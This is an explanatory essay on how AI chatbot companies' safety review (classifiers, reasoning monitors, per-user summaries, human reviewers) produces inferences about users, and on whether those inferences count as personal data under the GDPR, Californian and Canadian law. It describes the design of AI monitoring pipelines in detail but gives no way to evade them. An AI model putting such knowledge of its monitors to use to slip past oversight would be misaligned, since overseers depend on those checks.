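# AI-generated inferences about users in safety review: their legal and ethical status

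## How safety review produces judgments about users

Safety review is the automated and human checking of users' conversations and accounts for misuse or danger. Companies that run AI chatbots use it to find the small share of users who want help with fraud, weapons or violence, as well as users who may be about to harm themselves. Review starts from the raw log, the stored record of what the user typed and what the model answered. From that log, models produce safety inferences, which are scores, labels and written notes about the user's intent, state of mind or dangerousness.

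A company can act on an inference about a user from a safety review by changing how the chatbot replies, closing the account, or alerting a parent or the police. The inference can be wrong even when the log of the conversation is complete and accurate, and it can reach people who never see the log.

The account below relies mostly on what OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say about their own work. Both companies describe the stages of the process fairly openly but disclose very little about the settings. Anthropic, for instance, withholds the exact instructions it gives one of its monitoring models, to make that model harder to attack.

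### From detection to decision

Software does the first round of review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its detection tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it yields a match or no match. Inference begins with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, usually by giving each category a score. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm.

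OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers who use the company's free classifier, covers thirteen categories of content. The classifier gives each category a score between 0 and 1, which expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in it. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence, and the classifier flags it. The flag is correct because the frame shows violence, but the company learns nothing from it about the person who uploaded the frame. The "self-harm/intent" category comes closer to describing a person, since it covers content in which speakers express that they are harming themselves or mean to. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and not as automatic decisions to block.

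When a score is high enough, the system sets a flag, a mark on a conversation or account that records a possible violation or risk. A second, slower model may then assess the content. Ordinary classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples without being given the written policy behind the labels, whereas a reasoning model processes the policy and the content together and reasons in text to a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool of this type, Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall, meaning that they miss little, pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner checks it against a detailed list of categories. Such classifiers usually also catch a good deal of harmless material, which the second model has to sort out.

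OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, so its label is in effect a prediction of what an expert would decide. The company has also released a public version that returns its reasoning along with its conclusion. Anyone who saves that output has a short written argument about the user's message as well as a label.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way of looking beyond a single message, which Anthropic built for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or defrauding advertisers, and one request isn't enough to tell which. So a model first condenses each exchange into a structured note of a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which covers the user's intent and any real-world outcome.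 A further pass combines hundreds of these notes, usually from one user, into a report on that user's overall activity, with an analysis of possible harms and citations to typical exchanges. The model also assigns each report a harm tier, which determines whether it goes to a human.

Human reviewers come next. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems can miss intent and nuance, so its trained staff look at the flagged content, the conversation around it and any pattern of behaviour over time. They may find a violation or a sign that the user could commit violence, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it.

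When Anthropic launched the computer feature, its reviewers first read the model's report on the user. They opened the exchanges the model had cited, plus a random sample of others, only if they agreed that the report pointed to a violation. This is good for privacy because staff read fewer conversations, but it also means that reviewers saw the model's conclusion before the evidence, part of which the model had selected. The random sample is the main safeguard against a misleading report.

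Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to business customers who previously had nothing stored and must now accept 30 days of storage to use the most capable models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read their conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, for example after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Only a minority of cases receive a formal risk rating. When OpenAI's reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, they escalate the case for an investigation, in which the overall level of risk is assessed using "structured criteria" that the company did not list. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible danger to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

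Some risk ratings apply to accounts and do not involve the police. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, mentions accounts "assessed as higher risk". The model refuses a wider range of requests from these accounts, and the monitoring systems take in more context. A high rating therefore exposes the user to more monitoring, which can produce further inferences.

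Users may not notice the mildest actions. If a classifier at Anthropic detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that steers its answers. Stronger measures include warnings, limits on access and termination. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists severity and past violations among the factors OpenAI considers when choosing a measure. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.

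OpenAI can also block an individual who uses its models through another company's app, without blocking the app's other users, if the developer sends it a safety identifier. This is a stable code for each end user, ideally a scrambled form of an email address or internal user number. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company blocks an identifier completely when it has high confidence in a violation, and it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Its rules for hacking-related requests are milder. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company suspends an individual's access temporarily, after human review and warnings.

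Some safety reviews lead a company to alert a third person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature through which an adult names a friend or relative for the company to alert if the user seems at risk of self-harm. A small team reviews every case before an alert goes out and aims to do so in under an hour. That figure covers the whole wait, so it doesn't show how long anyone spends reading. The alert gives the general reason but leaves out the chat, which keeps the user's words private but gives the friend or relative no way to check the judgment.

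After a review, the company may hold the log, the scores and labels, any notes, the reviewer's decision and a record of the action taken. It may delete these at different times. According to an older Anthropic statement, *Data input controls and audit*, the company kept flagged prompts for up to two years and classification scores for seven.

### What each inference attaches to

The inferences differ in form, and also in how much of a person's activity they cover.

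| Inference | Content | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Category score | A classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that content belongs in a category | A message, an image or a whole chat |
| Intent label | A finding that the writer means to do something, such as self-harm | A message or a conversation |
| Written note | A description of what the user did or seems to want | One exchange, several conversations or an account's whole use |
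| Predicted age | An estimate of whether the user is under 18 | An account |
| Reviewer's rating | A decision on whether the activity breaks the rules, sometimes with a level of risk | A conversation at first, and the account once the company acts |

The last column matters because a rating on an account applies to every new conversation the user starts, including ones about cooking or tax. A later reader can check a score for one message against that message, but an account rating is harder to check because it rests on many exchanges. When Sumers and colleagues tested their own system, they could compare a note on one exchange with the exchange itself, but they found the quality of whole-user reports harder to measure because those reports contain more abstract inferences.

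### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, written notes that carry a judgment from one conversation into another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier context that bears on safety. They respond to a real problem. A user may hint in one chat at an intention to hurt someone, then ask a harmless-looking question in the next, and a model that sees only the second chat has no reason for caution.

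A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cyber safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a "limited time" but does not specify how long. When a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the summary to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. The announcement describes no other use, such as bans or reports to the police.

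Turning off memory or personalization in ChatGPT does not stop context from being used for safety, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says this use also applies to temporary chats, which otherwise do not create or update memories.

OpenAI tested both the effect of the new safeguards and the quality of the summaries. In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

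OpenAI reported more than 4,000 evaluations of the notes, with an average score of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. It concluded that the notes were generally accurate. They nearly always dealt with the right subject but were less reliable about the facts.

How much less reliable the notes are depends on the spread of the scores, which OpenAI did not publish. If every note scored either 4 or 5 for factuality, an average of 4.34 would mean that about two thirds had some small flaw. If every note scored either 5 or 1, the same average would mean that roughly one in six was badly wrong. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but the difference matters a great deal when a note is about whether a person is suicidal or violent. OpenAI also did not say who or what graded the notes.

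### Provided, observed, derived and inferred data

The main European Union law on such records is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, summarises the basic duties. A company must have a valid legal basis, collect as little data as it can, and use the data only for a specified purpose. It must also tell people about the processing and let them see their data.

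The controller for a consumer chatbot is normally the company that runs it. For business services, it is less clear who the controller is. In *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Help Net Security describes a scheme in which flags go to the business customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer has to judge what they mean.

Privacy specialists often sort personal data by how a company got it. Provided data is what people hand over themselves, and observed data is the company's record of what they do. Derived data is calculated from other data by a fixed rule, and inferred data is the company's estimate of something it has not been told and cannot see.

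ChatGPT's age check involves all four kinds of data. The user's stated date of birth is provided, the times of day they are active are observed, and the age of the account is derived from the sign-up date. The prediction that the user is under 18 is inferred, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* makes clear that it can override the date of birth the user gave. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets the teenagers' version of ChatGPT, and can leave it by verifying their age through an outside company with a selfie or an identity document.

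Derived data, such as the age of an account, is correct if the sign-up date and the subtraction are correct. An inference can be false even when every input is true. For example, inferring that a user is a teenager from the hours when they use a chatbot can be wrong because many adults use it at the same hours. Safety review also mixes the two kinds of data. A count of the flags on an account is derived data and may be accurate, but each flag is an inference. An account with five flags looks worse than an account with one, even if all five come from the same misunderstanding.

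### An invented case: the crime novelist

In a hypothetical case, a crime novelist living in the EU asks a chatbot about an attack that a character in their book will carry out. The novelist does not intend to hurt anyone. A classifier gives the chat a score of 0.87 for violence. A second model reads the chat and writes that the user "appears to be planning violence". A human reviewer confirms the finding in under a minute, and the company closes the account.

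The novelist is the data subject and the company is the controller. The GDPR applies even if the company has no office in the EU, because it offers its service to people there. What the novelist typed is provided data, the time of the chat is observed data, and the score and the note are inferred data. The score of 0.87 may be correct, because a chat about a fictional attack does contain violence, just as the frame from the war film does. The note is wrong because it turns a description of the text into a claim about the person who wrote it. The reviewer had time to read the note and perhaps a few messages, but probably not enough time to find out that the chat was for a novel.

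## Whether a model's judgment about a user is personal data

The GDPR covers only personal data. If the score and the note about the crime novelist are not personal data, the GDPR does not require the company to have a legal ground for keeping them, and the novelist has no right under it to see, correct or delete them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is the EU's highest court, and its readings of the GDPR bind national courts. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), it pointed out that exam papers, if they were not personal data, would likewise be exempt from every data protection duty and from the regulator's supervision.

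Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive used the same words, so court rulings on the directive still guide how the GDPR is interpreted. The UK kept the definition when it left the EU.

### Any information

In Nowak, the CJEU read "any information" to include opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, whether or not they are private or sensitive. The format doesn't matter either, so a score of 0.87, a one-word label and a paragraph of notes are all information.

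A false inference can also be personal data, so the company's note can qualify even though the novelist never had the intention it records. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and lets people correct it, and those rules would have nothing to apply to if false statements did not count. Excluding false statements would also give a company fewer duties when its inference was wrong than when it was right. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's national regulators, wrote in 2007 that information can be personal data even if it is not true or proven.

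### Relating to a person

Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and any one of these is enough. The CJEU applied this test to a case that resembles safety review, though the resemblance may not be obvious.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times when he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. The Irish data protection commissioner refused to investigate his complaint, relying on a rule for frivolous or vexatious complaints. The case reached the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the CJEU whether his answers and any examiner's comments on them were personal data.

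The court held that both the candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. The comments contain the examiner's opinion of the candidate's performance, their purpose is to record that opinion, and they can affect the candidate's career. The exam questions are not the candidate's personal data. In safety review, the user's messages correspond to the answers and the model's inferences to the comments. The company's usage policy and its instructions to a classifier are more like the exam questions.

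The table applies the test to the novelist's records, with an intent label added.

| Record | Content | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.87 for violence | Describes the text more than the writer | To find conversations that need a closer look | A second model reads the chat |
| Label for intent to harm others | Describes what the writer means to do | To separate dangerous users from harmless ones | The case goes to a human reviewer |
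| Note that the user "appears to be planning violence" | Describes the writer's plans | To help a reviewer decide about the account | The company closes the account |

The label and the note meet all three criteria. The score is less obvious, because a classifier assesses a piece of text, whereas an examiner assesses a candidate. A company could argue that 0.87 is a fact about a chat, just as 0.86 was a fact about a frame from a war film. That argument is weak once the company stores the score with the user's account, because it then uses the score to decide what to do about the user. Even a score that the company discards within seconds can affect a user if it causes their message to be blocked. The clearest exception is a score for text that no user wrote, such as a message that engineers invented to test the classifier.

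### Legal analysis and examiners' comments

In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three years before *Nowak*, the CJEU reached a different result on a file that also contained an official's judgment about a person. Three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see "the minute", an internal document in which a case officer explains a draft decision to a more senior colleague or justifies a final one for the file. The minute lists the applicant's personal details and statements, then assesses them under the relevant law. This assessment, the "legal analysis", runs from a few sentences to several pages. In a detailed one, the officer also discusses whether the applicant's statements are credible.

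The Dutch authorities used to hand over these minutes on request. They stopped in July 2009 because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers had begun to write less down. A safety team that did not want users to read its notes could give the same reasons.

The CJEU held that the applicant's details are personal data wherever they appear in the minute, but that the legal analysis itself is not. It reasoned that the analysis is at most information about how the authority applied the law to the applicant's situation. It also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have it corrected, which an applicant cannot do with a legal analysis. Access to the analysis would therefore amount to a right to see administrative documents, which data protection law does not provide.

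Korff (2014), a professor of international law, argued soon afterwards that the court was wrong to treat the directive as aimed solely at protecting privacy, and that its narrow reading defeated the purpose of data protection. Korff wanted the future GDPR to correct the judgment, but lawmakers kept the old definition of personal data, so any correction had to come from the court.

Nowak did not overrule YS. The court cited YS only briefly, as a contrast. It reasoned that exam answers and comments can be checked for accuracy and for whether anyone still needs them, so giving the candidate access to them serves the aims of data protection. Three of the five judges sat in both cases, and one of them prepared the draft judgment in both as rapporteur. These three presumably thought the two judgments compatible.

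The best way to reconcile YS and Nowak is to distinguish opinions about a person, which are personal data, from reasoning about what a rule means and how it applies, which is not. This distinction explains most of both cases, but not the credibility findings in YS. A statement that an applicant's account is not believable is an opinion about that applicant, with a large effect on their life, and would easily pass the Nowak test.

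The methods also conflict, which makes the two judgments hard to reconcile fully. In YS, the CJEU reasoned that the analysis was not personal data because the applicant could not use the right of correction to change it. In Nowak, it rejected the argument that information should be excluded from the definition because including it would give rise to rights of access and correction. Nowak is the later judgment and sets out the more general test, so it makes sense to read YS narrowly, as an exception for legal reasoning.

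Under either approach, the judgment "appears to be planning violence" is personal data, as in Nowak. It is a statement about the novelist's intentions and does not interpret any rule. The novelist can check it and offer evidence against it, such as the manuscript.

The output of a reasoning model is a harder case because the model applies a written policy and gives an argument. It might write that the policy bans attack planning but allows fiction, that this user asked for more practical detail than a story needs, and that the chat therefore breaks the rules. The remark about the user's request is an assessment of the user, but a company could claim that the remark about the policy is not personal data because it resembles the legal analysis in YS. Even then, any facts about the user in the argument would remain personal data. It is also doubtful that the exception extends this far, since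 YS concerned public officials applying a statute, while a chatbot company applies its own terms of use.

Wachter and Mittelstadt considered the position less settled than this. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, published in 2019, after Nowak, they wrote that the legal status of inferences was "heavily disputed" and that the views of the court and the regulators were inconsistent. They also thought the definition was not the most important question, because inferences are "economy class" personal data even when they qualify, with weaker rights in practice to see, correct and delete them. They proposed a new right to reasonable inferences to fill the gap. The novelist may therefore have limited power to see, correct or delete the note, even though the definition brings it under the GDPR.

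### Opinions and their authors in EDPS v SRB

The court ruled on opinions again on 4 September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote off the shares and some of the debt of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The SRB replaced the names on the comments with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not look up who had written them. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged the EDPS's decision in court.

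The CJEU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author because it expresses the author's thinking, so no further test is needed. It disagreed with a lower court, which had faulted the EDPS for not examining the content, purpose and effect of the comments before concluding that they related to their authors.

This shortcut makes the raw log easier to classify. If the novelist tells the chatbot what they think of the police, that opinion is their personal data without further analysis. The shortcut does not cover the model's note about the novelist, because the novelist did not write it. The test of content, purpose or effect still determines whether the note is the novelist's personal data, just as it determined whether the examiner's comments in Nowak were the candidate's. Those comments were also the examiner's own personal data, and a human reviewer's remarks about a user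 may likewise be the personal data of both the reviewer and the user. A model's note has no human author, so it normally concerns only the user, unless it mentions somebody else.

### Identified or identifiable

For most consumer accounts, the last part of the definition is easy to meet. The company has an email address and often payment details, so it knows or can find out who the user is, even if the staff who review a chat see only an account number. In Nowak, the CJEU found it irrelevant whether the examiner knew the candidate's name, because the institute could match the number on the script to a person. The court also repeated from its earlier Breyer judgment that no single person has to hold all the information needed for identification.

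A score tied to an account number is pseudonymised data if the company has replaced the user's name with the number and keeps the key that links them in a separate place. For the company that holds the key, the score is still personal data.

Signing up with an invented name and a throwaway email address is rarely enough to take an account outside the GDPR. Under the regulation's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. The test takes cost, time and technology into account. The company may have a phone number, a payment record or an internet address. The chats may also identify the user, since people tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses.

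In EDPS v SRB, the court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It may be personal data for the sender, who can reverse the codes, and not for a recipient who has no realistic way of doing so. But the court judged the SRB's duty to inform people about recipients from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, so that duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

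Suppose the chatbot company sends a thousand safety notes, without names, to an outside laboratory that tests their accuracy. The notes may not be personal data for the laboratory, but they are still personal data for the company, which should have told its users that such a laboratory might receive them. Whether the notes are personal data for the laboratory also depends on what they contain. A note that describes the plot of an unpublished novel and the town where its author lives could identify the author without any code.

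The safety identifier, the code that an outside developer sends OpenAI for each end user, is harder to classify. Any flag on that code is personal data for the developer, who knows which customer it belongs to. Whether it is personal data for OpenAI depends on whether OpenAI has a realistic way to identify the customer. A code made by scrambling an email address may offer less protection than developers expect, because anyone who has a list of addresses and knows the method can scramble each one and look for a match. The conversations may also name the user. A code that lets a company block one particular person arguably singles that person out already. A company in this position would be unwise to assume that its flags are anonymous.

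Aggregate statistics fall outside the GDPR if nobody can be identified from them. If a company publishes the share of its users it flagged for violence last month, that figure is not the novelist's personal data, although the company used personal data to calculate it. In a small group, a statistic can still identify someone. If a business with four chatbot users learns that one of them received a self-harm flag in March, the others may well guess who it was.

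Personal data can look like statistics in two cases. The reports that Sumers and colleagues described combine hundreds of notes, but usually about one user, so they are personal data however much they condense. A general finding about a group can also become personal when a company applies it to someone. For example, a company might find that users who ask about poisons at night are more often in crisis, and raise an individual user's risk score because of it.

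### California and Canada

The United States has no general federal law on personal data, so the closest comparison is the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act lists inferences as an example of personal information and defines an inference as the derivation of information, assumptions or conclusions from facts or other data. An inference falls under this example if the business draws it from other information on the list and uses it to create a profile reflecting things such as the consumer's characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour or attitudes.

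In Opinion 20-303, published in March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask a business for their personal information are also entitled to inferences the business generated itself, unless a statutory exception applies. This applies whether the business drew the inferences from the consumer's own data, bought data or public records. The business can withhold trade secrets such as its algorithm, but that does not by itself allow it to withhold its conclusions about the person. Attorney general opinions do not bind the courts, though judges usually give them weight.

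The GDPR's definition has no equivalent to the condition that the inference must help to create a profile. The attorney general gave the example of a business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. The item does not cover that inference because it does not help to create a profile.

A note that a user appears to be planning violence describes a predisposition, and a company that keeps the note on the user's account to guide later decisions is building a profile in the ordinary sense of the word. A safety summary would probably also count as part of a profile, because it carries a judgment about the user into later conversations. A category score that only blocks one answer might not. But a stored score could still be personal data, because the statute's list is not exhaustive and its general definition covers any information that a business could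 reasonably link to a consumer.

California law is also clearer than EU law about coded identifiers. Its definition of personal information includes persistent identifiers that can be used to recognise a consumer or device over time, so a business cannot easily argue that attaching a flag to a number instead of a name makes it anonymous. The definition excludes properly de-identified data and aggregate statistics.

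Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual, which is close to the European definition. In 2008, the Federal Court held that a person is identifiable if there is a serious possibility that someone could identify them from the information, alone or with other available information. The act does not mention inferences. The separate Privacy Act, which covers federal government bodies, includes the views or opinions of "another individual" about a person in its list of examples of personal information. That wording fits a human reviewer's remark better than a model's, but the list is not exhaustive.

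Canada's privacy commissioner has treated credit scores, which are also companies' estimates of how people will behave, as personal information. In 2020, the commissioner recommended that Parliament add inferences to the legal definition of personal information, because some businesses argued that inferences were their own product and not information about the customer. The novelist's note would very likely count under current Canadian law, but the legal authority for this is less explicit than in California or the EU.

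### The attempt to narrow the definition

The EU's definition of personal data has been under review since 19 November 2025, when the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus. The package would change several digital laws, including the GDPR. According to the legal news service Lexgo, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person. The Commission presented this as a clarification that would make pseudonymised data easier to share.

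The proposal resembled the ruling in EDPS v SRB but went further in at least one respect. Under its wording, information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A company that held safety notes under codes, and passed them to a developer who could match the codes to names, could therefore have argued that the notes were never personal data in its own hands.

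The change concerned only whether a person is identifiable. It did not alter the parts of the definition that cover opinions and assessments, so the novelist's note would have stayed personal data for a company that knew the novelist's email address. In safety review, the change would mainly have affected flags attached to safety identifiers and notes held by contractors.

A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission adopt acts setting criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal data for certain organisations. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that a test centred on the controller would miss modern ways of identifying people, such as inference and linking datasets. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the EDPS also firmly opposed the new definition. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski,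 warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

On the other side, CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a think tank partly funded by companies, called for a relative test of identifiability in Article 4(1). It argued that an overly broad definition of personal data diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter to individuals. This argument has some force for a contractor that cannot trace anyone, but less for safety review, where the record exists to support decisions about a particular user and can harm that user if it is wrong.

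Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, opposed the new definition early. A leaked Council draft of 20 February 2026 left it out, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that the Council's text also dropped the Commission's powers over pseudonymised data and its changes to the rules on automated decisions.

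On 21 October 2026, the Council adopted its negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Council kept the definition but wants new rules on pseudonymisation, with technical and legal guidance from the European Data Protection Board. A compromise text discussed in March (Council of the EU, 2026) provided for guidelines on when pseudonymised data may stop being personal "for certain entities". If the final law includes a similar provision, part of the argument about safety identifiers will be about the guidelines instead of the definition.

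The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. A few days later Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the work, said the reform should not amend the definition of personal data, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then. Until a new law takes effect, the current definition applies.

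## Legal grounds for profiling users, and the rules for sensitive inferences

The note about the crime novelist is personal data, so the company needs a legal ground for producing and keeping it. Producing it is also profiling, which Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. The article's examples include analysing or predicting a person's health, reliability or behaviour.

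Some detection tools, such as hash-matching, fall outside this definition because they don't evaluate a person. A violence score that blocks one answer and is then discarded is a borderline case, since the company may never use it to judge the user. But if the company stores the score with an account to help decide how dangerous the user is, the score is a prediction about behaviour. The note that the novelist "appears to be planning violence" is an even clearer example. Adding a human reviewer does not change this. The EU's national regulators explained in their 2018 guidelines that profiling needs some automated processing but can also involve people.

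The GDPR allows profiling under its ordinary rules, so the company needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Article 22 adds stricter rules only for some decisions made entirely by software. Two of the six grounds, consent and public task, fit safety review poorly. Anyone planning an attack could refuse or withdraw consent. The public task ground is meant for bodies such as tax offices, and in Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023) the CJEU thought it unlikely that a commercial social network had been given such a task.

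### Contract, legal obligation and vital interests

Meta v Bundeskartellamt was about Facebook combining its users' data with data from Meta's other services and from outside websites and apps. The CJEU examined the other grounds in Article 6, and its tests also apply to chatbots.

A company can rely on contract as its legal ground only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Being useful or mentioned in the contract is not enough. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* reports that the European Data Protection Board welcomed this as its own long-held position. A chatbot can answer the novelist's questions without scoring the novelist for dangerousness, so contract looks like a weak ground for the scoring. The Board's guidelines on contract conclude that monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud, a close parallel,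 probably goes beyond what a contract needs. That weakens the argument that a company must monitor users to enforce its terms against misuse.

A company can rely on legal obligation only if the duty comes from EU or member state law. California's law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, therefore cannot be the basis for profiling in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to score each user. In Meta's case, the CJEU told the German court to check whether any law required the company to collect and store data in advance in case an authority asked for it. A claim that the law requires a chatbot company to scan everything would probably fail the same check, although a narrower duty could justify a particular step.

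The vital interests ground covers processing that is necessary to protect someone's life. The CJEU held that a social network cannot use it "in a purely abstract and preventive manner", and scanning millions of chats in case one user is in danger is preventive. The ground becomes much more plausible once a reviewer has found a user who describes taking an overdose, because the danger is then concrete. So a company might justify the alert by vital interests and still need another ground for the scanning that led to it.

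### Scanning every conversation as a legitimate interest

The remaining legal ground is legitimate interests, which applies only if the company or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the user's interests and rights do not override it.

A company can easily identify a legitimate interest in safety review. The CJEU accepted network security as a legitimate interest of Meta's, and keeping a chatbot from being used for fraud or violence is similar. The interests of third parties, including possible victims, also count. When it collects users' data, the company must tell them which interest it is pursuing. It should define that interest as protecting its own service and the people its service could harm, because the court held that a private operator cannot in principle rely on an interest in passing data to the police.

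Necessity is harder to establish, because the company has to show that it could not reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively by less intrusive means, and that it uses no more data than it needs. On a social network, other users can report a threatening post, but usually nobody else sees a chat with a chatbot. Waiting for reports would therefore miss most dangerous users, and checking a random sample would miss nearly all of them. This is a good argument for some automated check of every conversation.

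The later steps may not all be necessary. A company can score a message, act on a high score and discard a low one. It can send only high-scoring chats to a second model, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner in some areas. A company needs a separate justification to store low scores for harmless messages, or to write a report on the whole activity of a user whom no classifier has flagged. Anthropic justified its summaries of computer use by arguing that some abuse, such as advertising fraud, shows up only across many requests. That is a reason to summarise the use of features where this type of abuse is likely, but not of every feature.

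The balance depends on what users reasonably expect, the scale of the processing and how it affects them, with particular care for children. Meta's personalised advertising failed at this step. The court noted that Meta monitored a large part of its users' online lives, which could make them feel continuously watched. A chatbot company has a better case in one respect, because it scans what people type into its own service and does not track them across the web. But that content may be more sensitive, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook.

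A score that software discards within seconds does the novelist little harm, and the possible victims of a real attack have a great deal at stake, so the balance probably favours the company at that point. The balance shifts as the company keeps the score, attaches a note to the account, shows the note to staff and closes the account. Quick deletion, limited access and a working appeal can improve the company's position, but it still has to justify each step separately.

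The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed part of this test for "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. For these, a company must still show necessity but need not balance its interest against the user's. California's privacy act does not require a legal ground in advance and relies more on notice, limits on use and rights to opt out. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses requires consent by default, but a company may collect information without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or of the law if asking first would compromise the information.

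### The grounds OpenAI and Anthropic name

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, lists the purposes for which the company uses personal data and the legal grounds for each. To prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, the company relies on legal obligation where it has one and otherwise on legitimate interests. It gives the same two grounds for investigating violations of its terms, "including by monitoring content", and for estimating users' ages. For protecting people, it adds vital interests and gives the example of safety alerts about teenagers. It relies on contract mainly to provide the service, such as processing a prompt to answer it.

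This broadly matches the CJEU's tests, since OpenAI's example of vital interests is an alert about a particular person, not the scanning of everyone. The current policy also discloses more than the November 2024 version, which listed preventing misuse among its purposes but didn't mention that OpenAI monitored content (OpenAI, 2024). The change strengthens the company's case that users can reasonably expect monitoring, at least if they read privacy policies.

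Anthropic's current legal grounds date from a privacy policy revision that took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as added clarity about its legal bases. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the old and new texts. In January, Anthropic relied on legitimate interests and legal obligation to prevent and investigate abuse. It now also relies on vital interests, and on consent where users choose to verify their identity with biometric data. To enforce its terms and usage policy, it relies on contract, and on legitimate interests in circumstances outside the contract.

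PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* called it unusual to list vital interests beside consent for an identity check. A simple explanation is that the same revision widened that purpose to include protecting "your safety or that of any other person", which vital interests fits much better. Anthropic's reliance on contract is more doubtful. Contract may be a valid ground for telling a user why an account is closed, but under the CJEU's test it is a weak ground for profiling users to find out who has broken the terms.

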